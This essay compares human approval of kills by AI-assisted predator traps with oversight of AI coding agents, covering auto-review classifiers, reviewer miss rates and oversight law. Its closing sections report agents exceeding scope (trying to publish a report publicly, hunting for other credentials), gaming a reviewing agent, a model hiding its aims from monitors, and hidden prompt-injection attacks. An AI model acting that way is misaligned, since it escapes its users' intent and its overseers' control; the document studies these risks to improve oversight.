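Of the objections to replacing human decisions, the moral one most clearly depends on the victims being human. A report by the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2022) refers to decisions about the life and death of "fellow human beings". The objection can be extended to animals, but that requires a separate argument, because people already accept traps for stoats that they would never accept for humans.

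The legal duties apply even less well to wildlife control. A soldier has to notice what a person is doing, because someone who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Stoats can't surrender, and conservation agencies kill them because the species preys on birds, whether or not a particular stoat has done so. Concerns about accountability apply in part. *Warfare* describes the concern that criminal law can't punish a machine because it has no guilty mind, and the reply that a person still chose to use it. That reply is weaker when the machine acts unpredictably, because blaming the user may then be unfair. Killing a rat is usually not a crime, so this matters mainly for protected animals and pets.

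Early work on the ethics of environmental robots barely addresses who should decide a kill. In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) discuss COTSbot, the robot that injects starfish, as an example of a robot with an ecological function. They ask whether using such robots tampers with nature, who must maintain a robot that an ecosystem has come to depend on, and what happens if people lose control of it. They don't ask whether a person should approve each starfish's death, even though COTSbot's developers approved each one during its first reef trials. The paper set out to list issues for later work, so the omission is weak evidence of their view on such approval.

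A separate decision does not seem to benefit the animal itself. If a stoat has a right not to be killed, killing it violates that right just as much when a person approves the kill as when a device's threshold triggers it. If conservation can outweigh the stoat's interest in living, the balance is much the same for the next stoat, so a manager can weigh it once for all of them. The feeling that someone should look at an animal before it is killed deserves some respect, but acting on it with a holding trap would keep the stoat confined and frightened until someone looked at its picture.

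Cats are different because the reason for killing one may not apply to the next. The ICRC (2026) wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which excludes objects such as trucks that may become military only through their use. In New Zealand every stoat is a pest by nature, but whether a cat is a pest depends on whether it has a home. Once a rule covers stoats, the manager doesn't need to know anything more about a particular stoat. Under a rule that covers cats, the manager still needs to know whether a particular cat belongs to someone. If it did, the manager also has to answer to its owner, who can reasonably ask whether anyone looked for a collar.

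## How can the two forms of approval be combined?

A project that kills both stoats and cats can authorize the two differently, and it can change its approach by place or month. The useful combinations reserve human attention for the animals where it is most likely to change the outcome, and differ mainly in how they select those animals.

### Live capture near houses, automatic killing elsewhere

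Managers can divide an area on a map and use a different form of approval in each part. Near houses, devices only hold animals, and a person decides at the trap whether to kill them. Elsewhere, devices kill animals without a person approving each kill.

A trap for the area near houses already exists in Australia. Bush Heritage Australia's *AI-Powered Innovation Targets Feral Cats to Protect Threatened Native Wildlife* (2025) describes the Humane Animal Net Device (HAND), a soft net that closes when software recognizes a cat. The device then sends an alert to a phone app by satellite or 5G, and someone goes to the trap, so a person decides whether to kill the cat. Earlier traps on French Island in Victoria, which had no recognition software, regularly caught bandicoots and echidnas.

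Having a person check each trapped animal is useful even when the trapping is careful. Scottish Wildcat Action used cameras to choose where to trap feral and hybrid cats for neutering and vaccination, but 13 of the 228 cats its staff caught, or about one in 18, were pets. They also caught some badgers, pine martens and a buzzard. Kill traps in the same places could have killed all 13 pets.

The staff time required depends on how many devices hold their catch. If 500 of 5,000 devices did so and each caught five animals per 100 nights, staff would make 25 visits a night. At 20 minutes each, the visits would take about eight hours, compared with 83 hours if every device held its catch.

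The boundary of the armed zone is the weak point, because cats cross it and poisoned cats can die outside it. Pedler and colleagues found collared cats dead 230 to 700 metres from the Felixer that had fired at them, and think some uncollared cats went as far as 1,300 metres. They advise caution near dwellings and call for tests of how much poison remains in the carcasses. An armed zone should therefore end well away from any dogs, which might eat the carcasses. Dempster reports that Victoria expects people to use Felixers mainly in remote areas, which would leave a wide margin.

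Rare species need the protection of a holding trap only if an automatic device could mistake them for a target or injure them by accident. DOC (2026) plans to put 40 AI traps that kill automatically around two populations of critically endangered *Powelliphanta* snails on New Zealand's West Coast. This seems right because rats eat the snails and a snail looks nothing like a rat.

### Confirming the first kills, then releasing the device

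Another procedure begins with a person approving every kill at a site. After a fixed number of requests with few or no refusals, the device starts to kill without individual approval. COTSbot's developers did roughly this with starfish. On land, the device must be able to hold the animal during the first stage.

In a small project, the first stage can last a long time. Nine devices sending requests at the rate the Felixers fired in Sturt would take about four months to send 74 requests and nearly 17 months to send 299. If none of the 74 were wrong, the manager could be 95% confident that the overall error rate was below 4%. If none of the 299 were wrong, that limit would fall to 1%.

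Software upgrades could prevent the stage from ever ending. The Sturt trial had 11 firmware upgrades in 30 months. If each upgrade restarted the count, nine devices would send only about 50 requests before the next upgrade. A manager could restart the count only for upgrades that affect recognition, but would have to rely on the maker to identify them.

A large network has the opposite problem. Five thousand devices would send 330 requests in one night, enough to meet either target, but most sites would send none. The manager would know how the devices performed on average but almost nothing about the site with the unusual wallaby.

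The early record also becomes misleading as control succeeds, because precision falls when targets become scarce. If control at Sturt had removed nine-tenths of the cats and nothing else had changed, the 304 firings would have fallen to about 41, including the same 12 errors, and precision would have dropped from 96% to 71%. The condition for release should therefore be a limit on wrong requests per trap-night, which doesn't depend on the number of cats.

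A careless reviewer also releases the device sooner, because the stage ends when the reviewer stops refusing requests. If reviewers catch only 70% of mistakes, 299 requests without a refusal rule out only error rates above about 1.4%, rather than 1%. A second person should check the pictures before the device is released.

### Asking only about the doubtful animals

A device can also use two confidence thresholds. It kills without requesting approval when the software's confidence is above the upper threshold, does not kill when it is below the lower one, and requests a person's approval when it is between the two.

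The idea comes from research on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If the penalty is *t* for declining and 1 for a mistake, the classifier should answer only when the probability of its best answer is at least 1 − *t*. For example, if passing a doubtful character to a clerk is a tenth as bad as misreading it, the machine should read only the characters it has at least a 90% chance of getting right.

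Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case. For a trap, that penalty also depends on how well the person answers. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) present ways to train software to account for this. The software learns to refer the cases where the person is likely to do better, which may not be the cases where the software is least certain.

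The same reasoning gives both thresholds for a trap. As before, let *p* be the probability that the animal is a target, *L* the loss from sparing a target and *H* the harm from killing a non-target. The reviewer refuses a share *c* of wrong requests and *v* of right ones, and each request costs *d* in wages and in the animal's wait. Sending a request then costs, on average,

*d* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H* + *pvL*.

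Firing costs (1 − *p*)*H* and holding fire costs *pL*. Comparing the three costs shows that the device should fire without asking when

*p* > (*cH* − *d*) / (*cH* + *vL*),

and hold fire without asking when

*p* < (*d* + (1 − *c*)*H*) / ((1 − *v*)*L* + (1 − *c*)*H*).

Suppose that killing a non-target is 19 times as bad as sparing a target, which would put a single threshold at 95%. Suppose also that making a request is a tenth as bad as sparing a target.

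| Reviewer | Wrong requests refused | Right requests refused | Hold fire below | Fire without asking above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% | 99.5% |
| Careful | 90% | 2% | 69% | 99.3% |
| Middling | 50% | 2% | 92% | 98.7% |
| Poor | 35% | 10% | 94% | 97.0% |

The device should send fewer pictures to a less accurate reviewer. If it sends every doubtful picture to someone who approves 65% of wrong requests, that person will approve the killing of many animals that the device would otherwise have spared. Under these assumptions, no request is worth sending unless the reviewer's refusal rate is at least 11 percentage points higher for wrong requests than for right ones.

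Suppose 260 animals score above 70%. Of the 200 that score above 99%, one is a non-target. Another 30 score between 95% and 99%, including one non-target, and 30 score between 70% and 95%, including five non-targets. A device with a single threshold at 95% kills 228 targets and two non-targets. With thresholds at 70% and 99%, the device kills the top 200 automatically and asks a reviewer about the other 60. A careful reviewer approves 53 of the 54 targets and, on average, 0.6 of the six non-targets. The total is about 252 targets and 1.6 non-targets, which is 24 more targets and slightly fewer non-targets than with the single threshold. The reviewer looks at 60 pictures instead of the 260 they would see if they had to approve every kill.

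The method fails when the software gives a wrong identification a high score. If an unfamiliar animal scores 99.5%, the device kills it before anyone sees the picture. The animals that score between the thresholds also tend to have the worst pictures, so the reviewer will probably do worse on them than on a general test. The methods in the deferral research address this by learning from the reviewer's past answers, but someone would first have to collect hundreds of answers about the local animals. Older Felixers can't use two thresholds because their LiDAR settings have no percentage.

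### A period in which someone may object

Under a veto, the device holds the animal and kills it after a set time unless someone objects. The reviewer only has to act on mistakes, which saves work when nearly all requests to kill are right.

If the device kills unless a reviewer vetoes it in time, a lost message leads to a kill, whereas under per-kill confirmation the animal is spared. In the satellite test in Gabon, just over half of the alerts arrived within 15 minutes. With a 15-minute veto over that link, nearly half of the animals would die before anyone could see a picture. The manager could start the countdown only after confirming that the picture had arrived, but an unread picture would still count as consent, even if the reviewer was asleep.

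A veto makes more sense when people have days rather than minutes to use it, and when they know something the reviewer doesn't. A project could photograph the cats around a site for a week before arming its devices, then show the pictures to residents. An owner might recognize a pet that a reviewer would have taken for a stray. This works badly for cats that look alike, such as grey tabbies, and someone would have to respond to residents who object on principle and claim every cat.

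The notice to neighbours that NSW EPA already requires could be adapted for this purpose. If a neighbour could delay the arming of the Felixer for a few days to fit a pet with a tag that deactivates it, the notice would give that neighbour a limited veto.

### Reviewing the pictures after the kill

Reviewing pictures afterwards limits how long a fault lasts, though it can't save the animals already killed. Suppose a fault makes a trap kill one non-target animal every two nights. If someone checks the pictures weekly, the trap kills at most about four before anyone notices the fault. With monthly checks it could kill 15, and with yearly checks more than 180. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between checks, the average number killed is half the maximum.

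Poison gel is a partial exception because death comes hours after the device fires. A picture sent within minutes might give a dog's owner time to reach a vet, but one saved to a USB drive would be seen too late. The New South Wales notice must advise owners to seek veterinary help immediately if an animal is poisoned.

Remote review is more important for new devices, which can need fewer visits. DOC is also installing 35 AI traps around three huts on the Heaphy Track. They need checking only once a year, while the traps they replace needed it every month or every four months. DOC's announcement doesn't mention any review of pictures, and if nobody looked at them between visits, a recognition fault could last a year.

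### How many kills should someone audit?

In a large network, people can check a random sample of kills. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean test record. If a share *e* of all kills are wrong, a sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong kill when its size *n* is at least

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

| Share of kills that are wrong | Sample needed if the auditor recognizes every error | Sample needed if the auditor recognizes half |
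| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 74 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The Sturt firings had an error rate of about 4%, so an auditor would probably have found an error among the first 74 pictures, which would have taken 37 minutes to check at 30 seconds each. But sampling would have been pointless, since checking all 304 firings would have taken only two and a half hours, spread over 30 months. Small projects should check every kill. Sampling starts to save work when a network makes hundreds of kills a night.

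One error in a sample is weak evidence of a serious problem. Even if 0.1% of kills are wrong, a tenth of the 1% standard, a sample of 299 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong kill. A manager who shut down the network after any error would therefore do so after roughly one audit in four.

A random sample can also miss a single faulty trap. Suppose 5,000 devices make about 2,300 kills in a week, and three of those kills are mistakes by one trap. An audit of 299 kills has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the mistakes. Auditors should therefore check some kills from every device over a season, and take a separate sample after each software change.

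### What existing networks record

The largest networks kill or monitor rats in towns, and their operators have far less to audit than a ranger with Felixer. Rentokil's *Keep rodents in check with PestConnect* counts 500,000 devices at 35,000 locations, or about 14 per location. PestConnect is mainly a monitoring system, so many of these devices may not kill anything. An alert gives the date, time and device, and a technician then responds. Rentokil (2026) promises customers "a full auditable trail of site visits", which would show whether a technician came but not necessarily what a trap killed.

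Anticimex, another pest-control company, runs connected traps that kill mechanically or electrically without poison. Modern Pest's *SMART Cities* explains that an infrared sensor in these traps responds to movement or to an object whose temperature differs from its surroundings. A young squirrel would trigger the sensor as easily as a rat, so protecting other animals depends on the trap's location and entrance. One model fits inside sewer pipes, where few other animals are present. A technician who empties a street trap can at least identify the bodies, which are better evidence of what was killed than a dark photograph.

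| System | Devices | What people can check | Ways to stop a kill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felixer | More than 180 in Australia | A photograph of every detection | Pet tags, cartridge limit |
| NZ Auto Traps | About 700 in New Zealand in early 2025 | Pictures sent by radio from the AI model | Off by day; AI model locks after recognizing a kea or weka |
| DOC's traps on the Heaphy Track and near the snails | 75 planned in March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
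| HAND | More than 100 planned at nine sites | An alert, then the live animal | A person can release the animal |
| PestConnect | 500,000 worldwide | Date, time and device for each alert | Not stated |

Felixer owners have the best records for an audit. Staff at Sturt uploaded their photographs to a cloud system that holds Felixer data from across Australia. Reviewers could use a shared archive like that to discover that one software version was firing at wallabies in three states, which no single project would notice. Neither the New South Wales order nor the requirements listed by the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group make anyone review the photographs once a unit is armed.

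The AT520-AI, a trap made by New Zealand's NZ Auto Traps, sends pictures to staff over radio relays. Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain* describes its use on Mount Te Kinga, where a project is trying to remove possums from 3,700 hectares. The traps cost $1,030 each and can run for six months without service. The relays are harder to manage, since lightning destroyed one and staff sometimes have to put a trap 20 metres from the best spot to get a signal.

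### Caps and stop conditions

A cap disarms a device after a set number of firings. If firings were independent and came at the average Sturt rate, a cap of two a night would disarm about ten of 5,000 working devices every night, while a cap of three would disarm one about every five nights. Three therefore seems a reasonable cap for cats, though it would be far too low for a self-resetting rat trap. Real firings cluster, because one cat may come back and some sites are busier than others. Managers should therefore set the cap from each site's record.

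The device should also send an alert when it reaches the cap, because a Felixer that has used all its cartridges looks much like one that has hardly fired until somebody opens it.

Caps on firings stop sudden faults but miss slow ones, such as a trap that kills one protected bird a week and never reaches three firings in a night. To catch these, the stop condition has to count mistakes found in the pictures, and the number allowed should depend on the species. A rule that stopped everything after any mistake, like the one on Bruny Island, would have interrupted the Sturt trial 11 times, or about once every 12 weeks. Nine of those stops would have been for kangaroos that the poison almost certainly didn't harm. A rule that allowed a few mistakes with kangaroos but none with bilbies would have stopped the trial once.

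That stop would have been useful. Before the Felixer fired at the bilby, staff had dragged the ground in front of it to look for cat tracks. Pedler and colleagues don't say that this caused the mistake, but someone could investigate such a change before arming the unit again.

Some stop conditions work without a person. By default, the AT520-AI arms only when its software calculates at least an 80% probability that the animal is a target, and it locks for a set period after identifying a species such as a kea or weka. Under the rule for choosing a threshold, 80% is appropriate if a dead kea is only four times as bad as a missed possum, which is a surprisingly low ratio for a threatened parrot. The lock partly compensates by protecting a kea that the software recognizes in one picture but would have mistaken for a possum in the next, though it doesn't protect one that the software mistakes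 for a possum from the start.

The evidence on that danger is encouraging but limited. The Te Kinga team watched unarmed traps with cameras for a year and saw no kea interact with them, so the trial was more a test of the location than of the software. RNZ quotes the company's operations manager, Haydn Steel, as saying that a couple of thousand pictures from kea enclosures all scored zero as targets. That is better evidence about the software, although a few captive kea probably account for most of the pictures.

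An operator may also need to stop devices remotely. Scoop's *Revolutionising Predator Control* describes a radio lock for cage traps that allows this. The Felixer rules in New South Wales and Western Australia don't require anything similar, so a manager who learns of a fault may have to drive to every unit.

A radio command also fails if the device never receives it. It is safer for the authorization to expire automatically, so that a trap disarms unless it has received a renewal within, say, the past week. If a relay broke, the project would then miss some stoats, but the failure couldn't leave a faulty trap armed all winter. Somebody would still have to find the cause of a trap's fault before renewing its authorization, or the same error would happen again.

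## What does the comparison suggest about overseeing other AI decisions?

Software developers face much the same choice when they use AI agents, programs that carry out a task by running commands, editing files and operating other software. The user can approve each action, as in per-kill confirmation, or give the agent standing permissions, such as permission to edit anything in one folder. Agents send far more approval requests than traps would, so there is now much better evidence about how people respond to them.

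### How often do people refuse?

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for its user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, while its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because an approval rate means little without knowing how many requests deserved approval. If the requests had been wrong as often as the Felixers were in Sturt, a perfect reviewer would have approved 96% of them.

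In one Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

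The testers worked in a test environment, so they had little to lose and would probably have been more careful with their own projects or their employer's database. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting its agent work longer, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the testers' 13.6% is far below even the 35% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students rejected.

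The published counts also show that adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. People and software tended to miss the same commands, as they probably would with dark photographs.

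People approve more in advance as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be right, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and most interruptions were not safety checks. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most commonly because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive.

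Independent research supports this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They also surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people seldom overstate their carelessness.

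Approval requests from AI agents are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and the request gave too little information in 31, with some cases involving both. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, whereas a reviewer who sees a photograph of a bilby can at least tell that the device has targeted the wrong animal.

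### What replaced the requests?

Many users replaced approval of each action with broader permissions before the companies did. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This is the weakest form of advance approval, since the user approves code that the agent hasn't written yet. The New South Wales order for Felixers has a similar gap for new software.

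In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Auto mode sorts actions by what could go wrong. The agent may freely read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project folder, where developers can usually undo a change. Most other actions, including shell commands and website access, go to a classifier, which is also an AI model.

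The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might sway its decision. A quick first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check re-examines everything flagged and reduces the false alarms to 0.4%. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the product goes back to asking the user, which works as a stop condition.

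OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it needs no approval. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

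Both systems make mistakes that a careful person would catch. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

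### Do people write better rules in advance?

Users could write their own standing rules instead of relying on automatic review. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task they had given it.

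One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average requests | Average time, including setup |
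| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

This is weaker evidence against deciding in advance than it appears, because the participants mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Where they had chosen "allow" or "never", the rules stopped 31 of 46 excessive actions, or 67%, compared with 33% under "ask" (calculated from the published counts). People who choose "never" may simply be more cautious, and their rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24.

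Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who approved each action separately, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but does not sound unwelcome. Yan also used one scripted day with no real money at stake. Some of the standing-rules group were recruited later than the others, but the result was similar without them.

Participants who reviewed every action in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but several differences should have made reviewing easier for Yan's participants. They had only 18 requests to answer, more than a third of them excessive, and each came with a plain-language description of its consequence. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones.

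### Laws that require a human overseer

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring that a person be involved. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight they require, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that the requirement then does harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting the agency and the seller shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

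Green would move the main safeguard to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. This resembles policy-level authorization with a public hearing, and it shares the weakness that institutions can overlook things too, as Australian regulators did with the Felixer's recognition software.

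Others accept much of Green's evidence but want to keep the overseer. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that, besides correcting errors, a person can slow a process down, explain a decision or treat the people affected with dignity. They argue that the law should specify which of these jobs the person is there to do. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) distinguishes people whose judgement forms part of a decision from those who correct a decision that a machine has made. By that distinction, a per-kill reviewer belongs to the first group and an auditor of past kills to the second. The reviewer needs time before the shot, while the auditor needs good records.

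These replies weaken Green's conclusion more than his evidence. A person whose job is to explain a refused benefit to the applicant can still be useful even if they catch few of the algorithm's errors. But if the law relies on that person to find the errors, someone should measure how many they find.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness probably helps a little, as it did among Skitka's students, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

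The law is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. Requiring separate checks is a good idea because working in pairs helped little in the experiments on automation bias.

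These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Regulators could use the delay to ask makers how many planted errors their overseers catch.

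### What carries over from traps

Counting the requests is as useful for agents as for traps. Unlike a cat, which leaves before anyone can reply, an agent can wait indefinitely, so the main constraint is human attention. At 30 seconds each, a person would take six hours to review the 720 Codex actions that left the sandbox, but a minute and a half to review the three that reached the user. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to change the sandbox boundary first, rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them.

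Organizations can also measure which mistakes their reviewers catch. Anthropic's swapped commands served the same purpose as a planted picture of a bilby, and a bank or benefits agency could test its staff with invented cases. It would also need to record correct approvals, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every mistake but is useless.

Confirmation works best for actions that are rare, slow and irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible. If agents requested confirmation only for those, 10,000 actions would produce 80 requests, or 40 minutes of work at 30 seconds each. The estimate is rough because an AI model classified the actions, often without information about the wider system. For reversible decisions, later review may be enough if someone does it. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit a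 month late, but the claimant may have been unable to pay the rent in the meantime.

Advance approvals need testing where they will apply. A command to publish code may be routine in one project and a leak in another, depending on whether the destination is private or public, much as a Felixer setting that suits the desert is wrong for a farm with Tasmanian devils. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks but 17% of real excessive actions. The two sets contain different kinds of action, but a manager who saw only the first figure would overestimate how well the classifier performs in ordinary work.

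It also helps if the maker can't see the test in advance. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented dangerous actions, waited for improvements and tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier one had missed, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. No regulator has asked for a similar test of a Felixer's software, though an assessor could easily withhold a set of local photographs from the maker to use in one.

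### Where a trap is a poor guide

A Felixer has one harmful action and stays where the ranger put it, so people can count how often it fires at each species and limit the damage by giving it ten cartridges. An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete files, send messages, spend money or change its own permissions. Two thousand harmless commands provide little evidence about a kind of command the agent has never used. Actions that look harmless one at a time can also do damage together, and a reviewer who sees each separately may miss it.

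An agent may also go beyond the scope its user approved. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. In another of the company's examples, an agent that couldn't log in began searching for other credentials. A trap doesn't try another method when a cat walks past it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

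Approving an area therefore gives much weaker protection with an agent than with a trap. A trap stays where someone puts it, so a map is enough. An agent needs a boundary that the surrounding system enforces, and some excessive actions happen even inside that boundary. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may technically do from what its user intended. A trap's user can state the intention once, as a list of species, but an agent's user states a new one with each task, often in a vague sentence.

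An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else, whereas a reviewer who spares a bilby has nothing more to decide until another animal passes. Users usually want the agent to keep trying, but this gives a harmful plan several chances to get through. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts by Codex to game the reviewing agent, and stop the work after repeated refusals. They also warn that their system isn't designed to catch a model that hides its aims, because such a model could send requests that look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox without sending a request.

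Error rates from normal use are less reassuring when someone is trying to cause errors. Nobody gains by making a device mistake a bilby for a cat, but attackers do hide instructions for AI agents in web pages and files. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those tested. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones.

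### Actions that still deserve their own approval

People who defend approval of individual actions can reasonably object that a 97% approval rate mostly reflects trivial requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrative access.

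Even an inattentive reviewer can be worth having if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to check, so checking all 1,000 takes 8.3 hours. A reviewer as poor as Anthropic's testers would stop the harmful one 13.6% of the time. On average, the checking would save time if the harm took more than about 61 hours to repair. If the same reviewer worked behind Anthropic's classifier and caught only six in 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, the break-even point would rise to about 1,460 hours. Few commands could do that much damage, but deleting a company's main database might.

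The developers who have gone furthest in replacing approval requests still keep some of them. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who now checks every action carefully. When Codex needs access to another application on the user's computer to operate it, OpenAI still sends the request directly to the user.

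Asking people to approve a whole plan may be a better use of their attention than asking about each command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a one-line command, while plans and previews of changes give people much more to judge. An approved plan can still go wrong when it is carried out, so its irreversible steps need their own approval. For deletions, one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed goes further, asking the agent to justify the deletion and, if the reason is good, preferring to do it personally.
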